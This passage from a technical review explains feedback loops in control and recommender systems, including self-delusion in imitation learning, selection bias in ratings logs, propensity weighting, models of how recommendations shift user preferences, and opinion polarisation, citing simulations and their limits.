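| Three blocks | Plans with variance | 422.64 | 146.30 | 568.94 |

The new controller reduced the total cost by 16.9 percent in the random system and 38.8 percent in the other. The usual controller kept its inputs near zero, where the measurements contain almost no information. The new controller used larger inputs, which added to the cost, but the improvement from tracking the state better more than made up for it. The two controllers' inputs differed most when the uncertainty was large.

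Choi and colleagues chose settings that favour their method. Its advantage shrank when the process was more stable, when inputs were penalised more heavily, or when the measurement was informative under any action. The method has no guarantee of stability. Both controllers were given the correct equations. Starting the search from the usual controller's plan sometimes gave much worse results than starting from random actions, because the search got stuck near that uninformative plan.

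### Why a system's own action is not evidence

A model trained to predict whole logs predicts actions as well as responses, so it can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the user's taste. The Kalman filter avoids this mistake because control theory treats an action as a setting that selects which measurement the engineer gets, and doesn't assign it a probability.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert, without being told where the prize was, correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always gets the prize. This is a perfect forecast of the expert, because if someone sees the expert open box 1, the prize is certainly there.

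Now the model has to choose for itself. It picks box 1 at random and updates on this choice as it would on the expert's, so it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. If it had picked box 2, it would have done the same for that box. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The correct probability is still one half, because the choice did not depend on where the prize was. The model should treat its choice as an intervention, an action set from outside the modelled process, so the choice is not evidence about the hidden causes that precede it. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

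A gambling example shows how the mistake can persist despite bad results. One of five arms pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert picks the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with 0.1. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that arm 3, rather than any given other arm, is the best to a third of their previous value. But if the model counts its own pull as the expert's, it also multiplies those odds by six, so they double after a loss. Ortega and colleagues showed three runs of such a model, and in two of them it spent most of its twenty pulls on a wrong arm. When they treated the pulls as interventions, all three runs ended mostly on the best arm. Three runs are a small sample, but the doubling of the odds explains the difference.

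Some actions in a log are evidence of a listener's taste. Suppose half of all listeners are jazz fans, and a human editor who has talked to them plays jazz to 90 percent of the fans and 20 percent of the others. If the log shows that the editor played jazz to a listener, the probability that the listener is a fan rises from 0.5 to 0.82 before any rating arrives. It would have stayed at 0.5 if a service had picked the track at random. The cancellation in Bayes' rule fails for the editor's log because the editor's choices depended on conversations that the log doesn't record. A service that ran the usual filter on this log would, on average, underestimate how much the listeners who were played jazz like it.

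The distinction disappears when the log contains everything the editor knew, and it matters little when later responses quickly reveal the hidden facts. Otherwise, a model needs special training to imitate an expert who has information it lacks. In Ortega and colleagues' scheme, the model acts, and an expert who knows the hidden facts then names the action they would have taken. The training penalises the model for giving that action a low probability. Recorded demonstrations are not enough in general, because the rest of a recording no longer applies once the model departs from the recorded action, and a similar recording may come from a case with different hidden facts.

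### A filter that tracks well and predicts badly

So far we have assumed that the service knows how tastes change. In practice it may use a simpler model, such as a random walk, in which the best prediction of the next taste is the current one. Suppose the true rule is still xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + 0.1uₜ + wₜ, and the service plays an item with u = 1 every round. The taste settles around 1, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1. A Kalman filter that assumes a random walk also settles around 1 and forecasts the ratings well.

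Then the service withdraws the item. The random-walk filter predicts that the taste will stay at 1, but without the item the taste loses a tenth of its value each round and is about 0.35 after ten rounds. The service cannot detect this decline, because the ratings contain no information about the taste when u = 0.

The filter's reported uncertainty is too small to reveal the error. If the filter is set for random steps with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the rating noise has a variance of 0.25, the reported standard deviation after the ten rounds is about 0.22, while the error is 0.65, about three times as large. Setting the filter for larger random steps would increase the reported uncertainty and speed up the correction once the item returned, but the prediction after the ten rounds would still be 1.

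A careful analyst might notice that the taste returns to 1 after random disturbances, which a random walk would not do, and switch to the rule xₜ₊₁ = 0.9xₜ + 0.1 + wₜ. This rule fits the log perfectly, but it also predicts a taste of 1 after the withdrawal. It is identical to the true rule while u is always 1, just as the two jazz listeners were indistinguishable while the jazz played. Updating the taste estimate more often can't solve this, because the error is in the assumed effect of the action. As in the factory, the service needs to vary its actions.

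### Learning how a taste changes

A service can learn the rule from ratings if it recommends at random for a while. In the one-feature example, the rating is the current item times the accumulated effect of earlier ones:

yₜ = uₜ × (0.1uₜ₋₁ + 0.09uₜ₋₂ + 0.081uₜ₋₃ + …) + noise

The service can estimate these coefficients by regressing ratings on the products of the current item and each earlier item. The first coefficient is the effect of an item on the taste, and the ratio of the second to the first is the share of the taste that persists.

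Sattar and colleagues proved a bound on the error of such a regression with a finite log. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound is proportional to √(d/T), where T is the number of rounds and d grows with the number of coefficients. For tastes with linear dynamics, the number of coefficients is proportional to the length of the history in the regression. With five features per item and a history of 11 rounds, there are 300 coefficients, and another round adds 30.

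The problem becomes much harder when the effect of an item depends on the present taste. For the second jazz listener, each jazz track moves the taste by a tenth of the remaining gap to 0.8. The present effect of a track from three rounds ago then depends on what the service has played since, so every combination of later items needs its own coefficient. With five features and 11 rounds, there are about 60 million coefficients. Each additional round multiplies that number by six, so keeping the same error bound requires at least six times as much data. Shortening the history is not always possible, because recovering the full dynamics typically requires a history more than twice as long as the number of hidden taste features.

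The exponential growth occurs because the taste is hidden. If the service could observe the taste directly, 35 quantities per round would be enough to predict the next taste in the same example. The growth is also in an upper bound, which doesn't prove that every method needs so much data. Sattar and colleagues believe that carefully chosen inputs could avoid this growth.

All these guarantees require the effects of old items to fade under every permitted sequence of recommendations. That excludes the second jazz listener, whose taste doesn't change while no jazz plays. The guarantees also require the service to draw items independently of the user's past ratings, so it has to suspend personalisation while it collects the data.

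## A recommender retrained on its own logs

Many recommenders treat every user's tastes as fixed. Even if that were true, the selection effect alone could leave a service with lasting errors.

Recommenders commonly use collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's rating of an item from other users' ratings. If two people have agreed about the items they both rated, the recommender uses one person's ratings to predict the other's missing ratings. It recommends the items with the highest predicted ratings, records the responses, retrains its model on the longer log and repeats the process.

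In an invented example, a music service asks new listeners to rate a jazz track and then plays one track a week. It predicts a missing rating by averaging the ratings of listeners who agree about jazz.

| | Jazz | Blues | Folk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Cleo | 3 | missing (would be 4) | missing (would be 5) |

The service predicts that Cleo would give blues 4.5 and folk 1.5, so it plays blues. She rates it 4. After retraining, blues still has her highest predicted rating, so the service plays it again, and she gives it another 4. She would give folk a 5, but the service never plays it, so no later rating will correct the prediction of 1.5.

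More users don't help. If a thousand listeners with Cleo's tastes sign up, the service plays them all blues, and its predicted folk rating for the next one is still the average of Ana's and Ben's. The service would need folk ratings from seven listeners like Cleo before it played folk to an eighth.

### When users choose for themselves

Cleo's service decides what she hears. On many platforms, users choose from a ranked list, and their choices can bias the log even if every item gets plenty of ratings. Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, model this with users who arrive one at a time. The value of item i to user t is

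Vᵢₜ = Qᵢ + θᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here Q is the item's quality, θ is a preference that the user knows and the platform doesn't, and ε is a surprise. The platform shows a score for each item. The user picks the item with the highest sum of score and θ, then reports V as a rating.

Suppose hotel A has a quality of 0.5 and hotel B 0.3. Each visitor has a 20 percent chance of having a private reason to like A, such as its location, and independently a 20 percent chance of having one to like B. A private reason adds 1 to that hotel's value for the visitor. If the scores are correct at first, A ranks first. The 64 percent of visitors without a private reason for either hotel book A, and so do the 20 percent with a reason to like A. Only the remaining 16 percent book B, and all of them have a reason to like it. B's average rating is therefore 1.3, which is higher than A's average of 0.5 + 0.2/0.84, or about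 0.74, even though B is the worse hotel.

If the platform uses average ratings as scores, B moves to the top and attracts the visitors without a private reason, so its average falls. Eventually both averages settle near 0.79 and the ranking keeps flipping, with B on top about 28 percent of the time. About 19 percent of visitors book the wrong hotel, no matter how long the log gets.

Schmit and Riquelme proved that the problem is general. Suppose there are K items, a visitor has a private reason to like each one with probability p, and the best item is on top nearly all the time. The best item then attracts every visitor who has no private reason to like any item, so its average rating approaches its quality plus p/(p + (1−p)ᴷ). The average of each other item approaches its quality plus 1. If the best item's lead in quality is smaller than (1−p)ᴷ/(p + (1−p)ᴷ), the runner-up gets the higher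 average, so the best item cannot stay on top. With 100 items and p = 1/50, this applies to any lead below 0.86.

The average rating is therefore not a consistent estimator of quality, and total loss grows in proportion to the number of users. The result also covers rules that include deliberate experimentation, as long as their scores converge to the average rating. More ratings of B don't help if they all come from people with a reason to like B. The choice is correlated with something the log doesn't contain, as with the thermostat that seemed to cool the room. The proof requires private preferences to be either 0 or 1, but in simulations with 50 items, the loss from using plain averages grew at a steady rate under all four preference distributions tested.

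One remedy is to ask guests how the hotel compared with their expectations. The answer is roughly V minus the sum of the score and θ. The private preference cancels, and adding the score back gives the quality plus noise. Schmit and Riquelme showed that, with unbiased ratings like these, the total loss grows only logarithmically with the number of users. The platform doesn't have to run experiments as the seller did, because users with unusual preferences try the low-ranked items anyway. The guarantee requires private preferences strong enough to outweigh the scores. It also requires guests to answer the question accurately, which Schmit and Riquelme did not test. The method doesn't work for a platform that records only clicks or viewing time.

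Good recommendations can also produce bad training data. In another of their simulations, 2,000 users each rated 40 of 500 items. A recommender then used matrix factorisation, which learns a short list of numbers for every user and item from the ratings. When the users had received perfect recommendations while producing the ratings, the new recommender did barely better than no recommender. This was true even when the simulation removed private preferences from the ratings, so the narrow selection of items was harmful by itself. A recommender trained on ratings of randomly assigned items did far better.

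### Does retraining make users more alike?

Cleo and Ana have different tastes, but both end up with blues. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, used a simulation to test whether retraining has this effect in general. Later studies have repeatedly built on their simulation. It had 100 users with fixed tastes and ran for 100 rounds, with ten new items in each. Every user chose one item per round and never chose the same item twice. Users knew fairly well what they liked but favoured items near the top of the list, so the tenth item had to be about six times as attractive as the first to be as likely a choice.

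Chaney and colleagues compared a random recommender and an ideal one, which knew everyone's true tastes, with recommenders based on popularity, item tags, friends' choices and matrix factorisation. In one version the recommenders trained once, after 50 rounds, and in the other they retrained in each of the last 90 rounds. Chaney and colleagues measured the overlap between two users' choices by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. They paired each user with the one the recommender rated most similar. They then subtracted the overlap the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender, because people with similar tastes should choose some of the same items anyway.

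When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they were trained repeatedly, it rose above the ideal level for every recommender except the random one, and kept rising without a matching gain in how much users liked their items. Users who lost the most compared with the ideal recommender also tended to have the most excess overlap. We would expect this correlation if the loop pushes people with unusual tastes towards the majority's choices, but it doesn't establish that the loop does so.

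Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) replicated the basic pattern in *T-RECS*. They rebuilt the simulation from its published description and ran 400 trials per recommender, where the original had ten. Retraining again produced much more excess overlap than a single training. The description didn't specify some details, such as whether a new item stays in a user's list after its first appearance, so they had to test several interpretations.

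It is less clear that the feedback loop causes the excess. Chaney and colleagues compared each recommender with an ideal one, so their measure also includes any similarity that comes from the recommender's simplifications. Krauth and colleagues instead compared matrix factorisation trained on its own logs with the same method trained on ratings of random items. In their version of Chaney's simulation, the recommender trained on random items made users more alike than the one trained on its own logs. In a second simulation, based on real film ratings, the loop did increase similarity. So a recommender can make users more alike even without a feedback loop, perhaps because it describes each user with only a few numbers.

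Newer simulations start from real purchases. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the Amazon histories of 2,191 people to simulate 24 months of shopping with monthly retraining. It varies the adoption rate, the share of purchases that shoppers pick from the recommendations. For the other purchases, the simulated shoppers favour popular products and ones they have bought before, so their tastes are not strictly fixed.

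They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over products and approaches 1 when one product dominates. At the end of the run, the average shopper's coefficient was 11 to 35 percent lower with full adoption than with no adoption, depending on the recommender. For most recommenders, the coefficient for all purchases combined was higher with full adoption, by as much as 28 percent. Individuals seemed to buy a more diverse mix while the market became more concentrated, a combination known as the diversity paradox.

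*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) added music listening data and followed the users month by month. Individual diversity fell over time at every adoption rate. With higher adoption, users started from a more diverse level, but their diversity still declined. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the individual half of the paradox is an artefact of looking only at the end of the run.

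However, the decline is weak evidence against recommenders. The adoption rates in the study include zero, at which users ignore the recommendations, so part of the decline may come from how the simulated users choose on their own. The measure also covers only products the person has already bought, so trying something new can count as a loss of diversity. Someone who has bought coffee ten times and tea ten times has a coefficient of 0, which rises to 0.29 if they try juice once.

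Both studies found that not every recommender makes users more alike. The size and even the direction of the effect depend on the recommender and the catalogue. In the 2025 study, full adoption of one recommender increased the similarity between shoppers by 110 percent, while full adoption of another reduced it by 33 percent. In the 2026 study, similarity more than doubled for three of eight recommenders on the Amazon data, but never rose by more than about 15 percent on the music data. Both studies used users who choose without recommendations as the baseline, while Chaney and colleagues used ideal recommendations.

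### Random exposure

The most direct correction is to recommend something at random occasionally, which supplies the excitation that the log lacks. If Cleo's service has a 5 percent chance each week of picking one of the three genres at random, the probability that it plays folk at least once in a hundred weeks is 81 percent. Because the ratings in this example have no noise, one rating of 5 is enough to correct its recommendations.

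Krauth and colleagues used random exposure as a benchmark. In their simulations, a recommender that recommended its best guesses but was trained on ratings of randomly drawn items usually predicted ratings better than one trained on a corrected log. A real service can't easily do this, because its users would have to rate the random items as well as the recommended ones.

Random exposure works if users try what they are shown and rate it, regardless of their private preferences. A travel site can't send guests to random hotels, and if guests can decline, those who accept are again a selected group. If tastes change, the service also has to keep experimenting, and the random items may themselves change tastes, as random jazz did for the second listener in the introduction.

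### Weighting by the probability of exposure

A service that recommends some items more often than others can correct for the resulting bias in its ratings if it has recorded the probability of each recommendation. Suppose 50 listeners would rate folk 5 and another 50 would rate it 1, so the true average is 3. The service plays folk to 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. It logs 45 ratings of 5 and five ratings of 1, which average 4.6.

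The correction is to weight each rating by one over the probability that the service would play folk to that listener. The 45 high ratings then count as 45/0.9 = 50, the five low ones as 5/0.1 = 50, and the weighted average is 3. In a brief test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make users' choices less alike and make users like what they chose more.

The method requires a probability above zero for every listener, a condition that statisticians call positivity. It can't help Cleo, because her service never plays folk and so has no rating to weight. Very small probabilities also amplify noise. If the service plays folk to someone with probability 0.01, that person's rating counts a hundred times, including any noise in it. The service must also know the probabilities, which it doesn't if users choose for themselves. For example, whether a guest books hotel B depends on a private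 preference that the platform never sees.

Weighting corrects for how often each kind of listener appears in the log, but it can't correct the ratings. Suppose hearing a folk track makes a listener like folk a little more. After nine folk tracks, the listener gives a higher rating than they would have at the start, and weighting that rating can't recover the one they would have given then.

### The causal adjustment

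Krauth and colleagues extended weighting to services that retrain repeatedly. Past ratings affect the next recommendation only through the fitted model. The service can therefore compute the probability of each recommendation from the model instead of estimating it from data about the user. It treats the recommendation as an intervention and uses this probability to weight the rating.

Positivity is a problem here because many services never recommend the same film to the same person twice. After the first time, the probability is zero. Krauth and colleagues fill this gap by letting the old rating stand in for the ones the service can no longer collect. If there are N pairs of a user and an item, and the service recommends one new pair per round, a rating from round s has the following weight in round t:

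weight = N/(N − s) × [(t − s) + (N − t)/(N − s + 1) × 1/P]

P is the probability with which the service chose that pair. For example, if N = 100 and t = 50, a rating from round 10, when 91 pairs were left, has a weight of exactly 100 if the service chose at random (P = 1/91). The weight is 57 if the pair had a 5 percent chance of being chosen, and 350 if it had a 0.2 percent chance. All the weights approach 100 as t approaches N, because a complete table of ratings needs no correction.

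For a table with these gaps, the correction is unbiased under three conditions:

- Every pair has some chance of being recommended in at least one round.
- Recommending an item to one user doesn't affect other users' ratings, or ratings of other items, in that round.
- A user's response to an item has the same distribution in every round.

The model also takes for granted that users rate everything the service recommends, so it doesn't cover the hotel guests.

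In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the adjustment reduced the mean squared error of predicted ratings from 2.00 to 1.82. The best earlier correction tested reached 1.90, and giving popular items less weight barely helped (1.99). These gains are modest, and the simulated users fit the assumptions. Researchers have rarely tested corrections of any kind realistically. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a correction over repeated retraining or on live users. More than half of the 24 measured only performance, such as the share of recommendations that users click, and Cleo's service might do well on that kind of measure.

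The third condition rules out changing tastes, since an old rating can't replace a new one if the user has changed. Krauth and colleagues suggest extending the model of taste to include the date. That could work for the first jazz listener from the introduction, whose taste for jazz grows on its own, but not for the second, whose taste depends on what the service plays. In their causal model, a recommendation affects its own rating and later recommendations, but never the user's taste.

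### Recovering the original ratings from one snapshot

All these corrections require some control over the recommendations or a record of how the service made them, but outside researchers often have only a table of ratings. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to work backwards from such a table to the ratings users would have given without the recommender. They acknowledge that this is impossible without strong assumptions, because any rating could reflect either the user's own preference or the recommender's influence.

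The main assumptions are that the recommender scores items by their similarity to items the user has already rated, and that users accept its suggestions with a constant probability α. Accepted suggestions enter the ratings table and affect the next round of similarities. The other assumptions are that each user's average rating and the overall size of each item's ratings stay roughly the same, and that the recommender's influence is weak enough for its repeated effects to add up to a finite total.

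Under these assumptions, the loop exaggerates patterns that are already strong. A table of ratings is a sum of patterns, such as one in which people who like one action film like the others. Each pattern has a strength, its singular value. If the original strength is σ, the strength in the observed table is

σ_observed = σ / (1 − ασ²)

With α = 1, a pattern of strength 0.5 grows to 0.67 and one of strength 0.9 grows to 4.7, so the ratio between them rises from 1.8 to 7.1. Sinha and colleagues solve the equation for σ, shrink every pattern back to its original strength and reassemble the table.

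They then compared the reconstructed and observed ratings and calculated the share that showed signs of influence. It was 4 to 5 percent in two sets of joke ratings collected without a recommender, 27 percent for Netflix, and 28 to 38 percent for three sets from the film site MovieLens. In an online music experiment, the share was 11 percent when listeners could not see how often others had downloaded a song and 15 percent when they could. So the method gives higher scores to data known to involve more feedback. But nobody knows the original ratings in these datasets, so the comparison can't show that the reconstruction is right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that Netflix scored lower than MovieLens because its recommendations matched people's true tastes better, but the data can't confirm this either.

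A single table also doesn't determine α. The researchers set it to 1 for all the real datasets because this showed the recommender's effects most clearly. In the example above, that choice makes the stronger original pattern 1.8 times as strong as the weaker one. Setting α = 0.5 would make the ratio 2.2 and reproduce the observed table equally well. If there was no recommender, the true ratio is 7.1. The original ratings therefore can't be identified from the table unless α is known from another source.

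In this model, the original ratings stay the same in every round, and the recommender only adds to them. If a service has taught someone to love jazz, their high ratings for jazz are sincere, but the method may still remove them as the recommender's influence. It cannot distinguish this listener from someone who merely accepted a suggestion.

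## A recommender whose users come to like what they are shown

If recommendations change what users like, a service needs a rule for that change to infer a user's original taste from its log or predict their future taste. In one such rule, proposed by Dean and Morgenstern, a user's taste moves towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

As before, a taste p and an item q are lists of numbers, and the rating is the sum of the products, p·q. Dean and Morgenstern scale both lists to length 1, so that only their directions matter, and call this rating the affinity. It is 1 if the directions agree, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After the service shows q, the new taste is

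p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

where the step size η measures how impressionable the user is.

Suppose the service shows the same item in every round. The taste has a part along q and a part at right angles to it. Each update multiplies the part along q by 1 + η and leaves the other part alone, and rescaling doesn't change their ratio. The sideways part therefore shrinks, relative to the part along q, by a factor of 1 + η per round. If a is the affinity, the square of this ratio is 1/a² − 1, so

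1/aₜ² − 1 = (1/a₀² − 1) / (1 + η)²ᵗ

With a starting affinity of 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, the left side starts at 3. After twenty rounds it is 3/45.3, or 0.066, so the affinity is 0.97. A user who starts at −0.5 ends at −0.97, because the affinity never changes sign.

If the service picks an item with a starting affinity of 0.05, barely above indifference, the affinity reaches 0.97 after 46 rounds instead of 20. Over an unlimited number of rounds, the ratings for this item fall short of perfect by about 25 points in total, compared with 4.5 points for the item that started at 0.5. Both totals are finite, so the average rating approaches 1 either way, and the service needs only the sign of the initial affinity to achieve this.

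Finding the sign is easy if the service has one item the user likes and one the user dislikes, pointing in roughly opposite directions. In Dean and Morgenstern's procedure, the service picks one of them at random, shows it for a while and adds up the noisy ratings. If the total is negative, it switches permanently to the other item. With affinities of 0.5 and −0.5, a noise variance of 0.25 and 10,000 planned rounds, the test takes about nine rounds. Starting with the disliked item does little harm, because it pushes the user's taste towards the liked item.

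Users who are repeatedly shown the same item they like end up with the same taste, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse. This removes the variety among the users around each item, but it need not split the population into two camps.

### Recovering the original taste

A log with only one item can't show what else the user liked. Two listeners might both have an affinity of 0.5 for jazz, with the rest of one listener's taste for folk and the rest of the other's for blues. If the service plays only jazz, both give ratings of 0.50, 0.54, 0.57 and so on, and their logs never differ.

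Dean and Morgenstern proved that more varied items remove this ambiguity. If the items span the space of tastes, meaning that no direction is at right angles to all of them, the initial taste is locally identifiable from noiseless ratings. That is, no other taste close to the true one would have produced the same ratings.

A direct calculation rules out a very different taste that fits equally well, which the theorem does not. Suppose a listener's taste is 0.6 for jazz and 0.8 for folk, and the step size is 0.1. The service plays a jazz track and gets a rating of 0.6. Since the taste has length 1, the folk part must be 0.8 or −0.8. The track raised the jazz part to 0.66, and rescaling then divided both parts by √(1 + 0.21 × 0.6²), or 1.037. The service can compute this number from the rating. When it next plays a folk track and gets a rating of 0.771, it multiplies by 1.037 and recovers 0.8.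 The same method works with more features, as long as the items span the space, because the service can compute from each noiseless rating exactly how far the recommendation moved the taste.

This calculation depends on knowing the rule. A service that assumed fixed tastes and averaged the first twenty ratings of the item that started at 0.5 would estimate the affinity at 0.78, which is neither the original value nor the present one. A wrong assumption doesn't always prevent learning, though. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a bandit, an algorithm that learns from the feedback to each recommendation. The bandit treats users' tastes as fixed although they move towards what it recommends, and under certain conditions it still learns their preferences. But because the preferences keep changing in the meantime, learning them is different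 from learning what the users liked at the start.

Dean and Morgenstern leave noisy ratings to future work. The Kalman filter doesn't apply directly, because the rescaling makes the update rule nonlinear. Repeated recommendations also make a listener's original taste harder to infer. Two listeners with initial affinities of 0.4 and 0.5 reach 0.95 and 0.97 after twenty rounds of the same item, and by then a noisy rating hardly distinguishes them. Most of the information about the original taste is in the early ratings.

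### Keeping a taste where it was

A user's original taste matters to a service that wants to leave its users' tastes unchanged. In this model, tastes change only in response to recommendations, so the taste before the system acted is also the taste the user would have had without it.

The service can't keep a taste in place by always showing the closest item, because the taste moves to that item. Dean and Morgenstern instead have the service draw items at random, with fixed probabilities. Let Σ be the average of qqᵀ under those probabilities. On average, a round multiplies the taste by I + ηΣ before rescaling, so the taste turns towards the direction that Σ stretches most, its dominant eigenvector. The service chooses the probabilities so that this direction is the original taste.

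Suppose two tracks are 60 degrees apart and a listener's taste lies halfway between them, with an affinity of 0.87 for each. If the service plays each track half the time, their pulls on the listener's taste cancel on average.

The proof of convergence assumes that listeners become less impressionable over time, with a step size that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. If the step size stays constant, each track keeps moving the listener's taste a little, so it never settles completely. The catalogue must also contain suitable items on all sides of the target, and the service must recommend mostly those close to it.

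The method needs the listener's original taste as an input, but that is the quantity in doubt. Suppose the service wrongly believes that the same listener is 20 degrees from one track and 40 from the other. The listener initially rates both tracks 0.87. The service plays the first track 61 percent of the time, and the taste drifts by 10 degrees to where the service thought it was. The ratings are then 0.94 and 0.77, as the service predicted. The policy was designed to leave the taste unchanged but has shifted it, and later ratings will all be consistent with the service's wrong estimate of the original taste.

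### Where extreme tastes come from

An affinity in this model can't exceed 1. In other models, interest can grow without limit, or opinions move to the ends of their range. Either can result from the user's own response, the recommender's policy or the estimate of the user's preferences.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model the feedback as a change in the user's interests. Interest in an item can be any real number μ, and interest in one item doesn't affect interest in another. In their simplest version, each showing changes μ to (1 + k)μ + b. If k is between −2 and 0, interest converges to −b/k. The two jazz listeners from the introduction follow this rule while only jazz plays, with k = −0.1 and b = 0.08, so both converge to 0.8. If k is positive, interest moves away from −b/k at an increasing speed. With k = 0.1 and b = −0.05,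 −b/k is 0.5, so a listener who starts at 0.51 grows steadily more interested, while one who starts at 0.49 loses interest and comes to dislike the item more and more.

When changes in interest are random, Jiang and colleagues call interest weakly degenerate if it eventually exceeds every limit, even if it keeps coming back, and strongly degenerate if it eventually stays beyond every limit. Weak degeneracy is not alarming in itself. Even the taste in the Kalman filter example, which lost a tenth of its value each round, is weakly degenerate, because bell-curve noise eventually carries it past any level. Their conditions for strong degeneracy are more demanding. The steps must be limited in size, and at the extremes interest must tend to move further out by at least some fixed amount per round.

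In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, a click raises μ, the user's interest in an item, by δ, and a missing click lowers it by δ. The probability of a click rises with μ and is 0.73 at μ = 1, so if δ is 0.01, each showing at that point raises μ by 0.0046 on average. But δ is drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so it is negative for about half the items. For those items a click lowers μ and a missing click raises it, so μ tends back towards zero. This contradicts the paper's statement that interest in every item grows without limit.

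*Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, a tutorial by De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), gives an example in which the user is stable but the recommendation policy drives opinions apart. Each round, the user's opinion, a number between 0 and 1, moves a fixed share of the way towards the recommended content. It would settle at 0.6 if the service kept recommending 0.6. But the service recommends 1 to everyone above 0.5 and 0 to everyone else. If the share is a tenth, two users who start at 0.49 and 0.51 are at 0.06 and 0.94 after twenty rounds.

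Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2019), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, add a reader whose initial opinion keeps pulling and a recommender that has to learn from clicks. The opinion o lies between −1 and 1, and each headline takes a position p of +1 or −1. After a headline, the new opinion is

αo₀ + βo + γp

where o₀ is the initial opinion and the three weights add up to 1. The reader clicks with probability ½ + ½op. The recommender usually shows the position with the higher click rate so far, and shows the other with probability ε. Headlines influence the reader even without a click, so any bias in the opinion comes from what the recommender shows.

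Suppose the initial opinion is 0.2, β is 0.8 and the other two weights are 0.1. Once the recommender has settled on +1, the long-run averages are:

| Chance of showing the other position (ε) | Opinion | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.50 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.10 | 50% |

The initial opinion keeps the reader from reaching 1 even when every headline is positive. Rossi and colleagues also found, in their simulations and analysis, that randomness makes opinions less extreme but reduces clicks.

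A few unlucky clicks at the start can also lead the recommender to settle on −1. With ε at 10 percent, the same reader's average opinion then approaches −0.3. The reader clicks on 65 percent of the negative headlines and 35 percent of the positive ones, so the recommender keeps favoring negative headlines. If it had settled on +1, the reader would have clicked on 75 percent of the positive headlines and 25 percent of the negative ones. In both cases the recommender correctly estimates the reader's preferences, which it has helped to shape.

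In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), the service's estimate of a user's preferences keeps growing more extreme. The service gives each item a score and converts it into a predicted probability that the user will like the item. The true probability is always higher than predicted if the score is positive, and lower if it is negative. For a user of medium sensitivity, a score of 0.5 gives a prediction of 62 percent, but the true probability is 79 percent. The service therefore raises the score. At a score of 1, its prediction of 73 percent is still too low, because the true probability has risen to 85 percent.

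Kalimeris and colleagues proved that the average update makes the estimate larger in every round, provided the items span the space. The only estimate that would not change is zero for everything, and it is unstable. In their simulations, the probability of liking an item moved towards either 0 or 1. Even when only 0.1 percent of the items were of a problematic type, a user who initially leaned towards that type became increasingly likely to be shown it.

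The weak point of this model is that the estimate changes the user's true preferences directly. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* that this may be the wrong causal relationship. For example, if the service restored last month's estimate from a backup, the user's preferences in the model would change immediately, before the user saw any new recommendation.

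### What slows the change

More accurate predictions can speed up the change in a user's interests. Jiang and colleagues simulated a user who sees five of 100 items per round for 5,000 rounds. Interests changed fastest when the recommender was told which items the user's interest would grow in most quickly. A recommender given the user's exact current interests came next, followed by two bandits that estimated those interests from clicks, and then random recommendations. Adding a little noise to the recommender with exact interests made the change faster, because by chance it found items in which the user's interest grew faster. Adding more noise slowed the change.

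If every showing can push the interest further out, the service can prevent degeneration only by limiting how often it shows each item. To do this indefinitely, it needs new items in proportion to the number of rounds. When the catalogue grew more slowly, with the square root of time, random recommendations largely stopped the degeneration, as did a bandit that tries every new item before repeating an old one. A bandit that explores less needed the catalogue to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The two recommenders with perfect knowledge kept pushing interests outward in every case.

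New items may help less in practice than in this model, which treats each item as unrelated to the rest. A listener who hears a thousand jazz tracks once each can still come to love jazz. Kalimeris and colleagues criticise this assumption because collaborative filtering relies on similarities between items.

In De Pasquale and colleagues' example, making a fifth of the content random has only a modest effect, with users who start above 0.5 typically ending up near 0.9 instead of 1. A ranking that must include other viewpoints can do better than random choice, because it can pick items from those viewpoints that match the user's other interests. Lankireddy and colleagues found that algorithms that explore less can polarise preferences.

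Kalimeris and colleagues slowed the loop by having the service update its estimate in smaller steps. In their simulations, this reduced both the growth of the estimate and the narrowing of recommendations. Their proof shows that the estimate keeps growing, but not that it grows without limit. It would level off if the updates shrank fast enough.

### When the best recommendation is unstable or doesn't exist

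A designer might try to keep opinions moderate by penalising extreme ones in the service's objective. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* works out how strong the penalties must be. With several terms left out, the service minimises the total over time of

−w·x·u + x² + u²

x is a user's opinion, with 0 as neutral, and u is the stance of the recommended content. The first term, weighted by w, rewards engagement, which is high when opinion and content agree. The other terms penalise extreme opinions and strong recommendations.

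If the service matches the content to the opinion, so that u = x, the sum becomes (2 − w)x². Extreme opinions then worsen the service's result if w is below 2 and improve it if w is above 2. With other weights on the penalties, w² must stay below four times the product of those weights.

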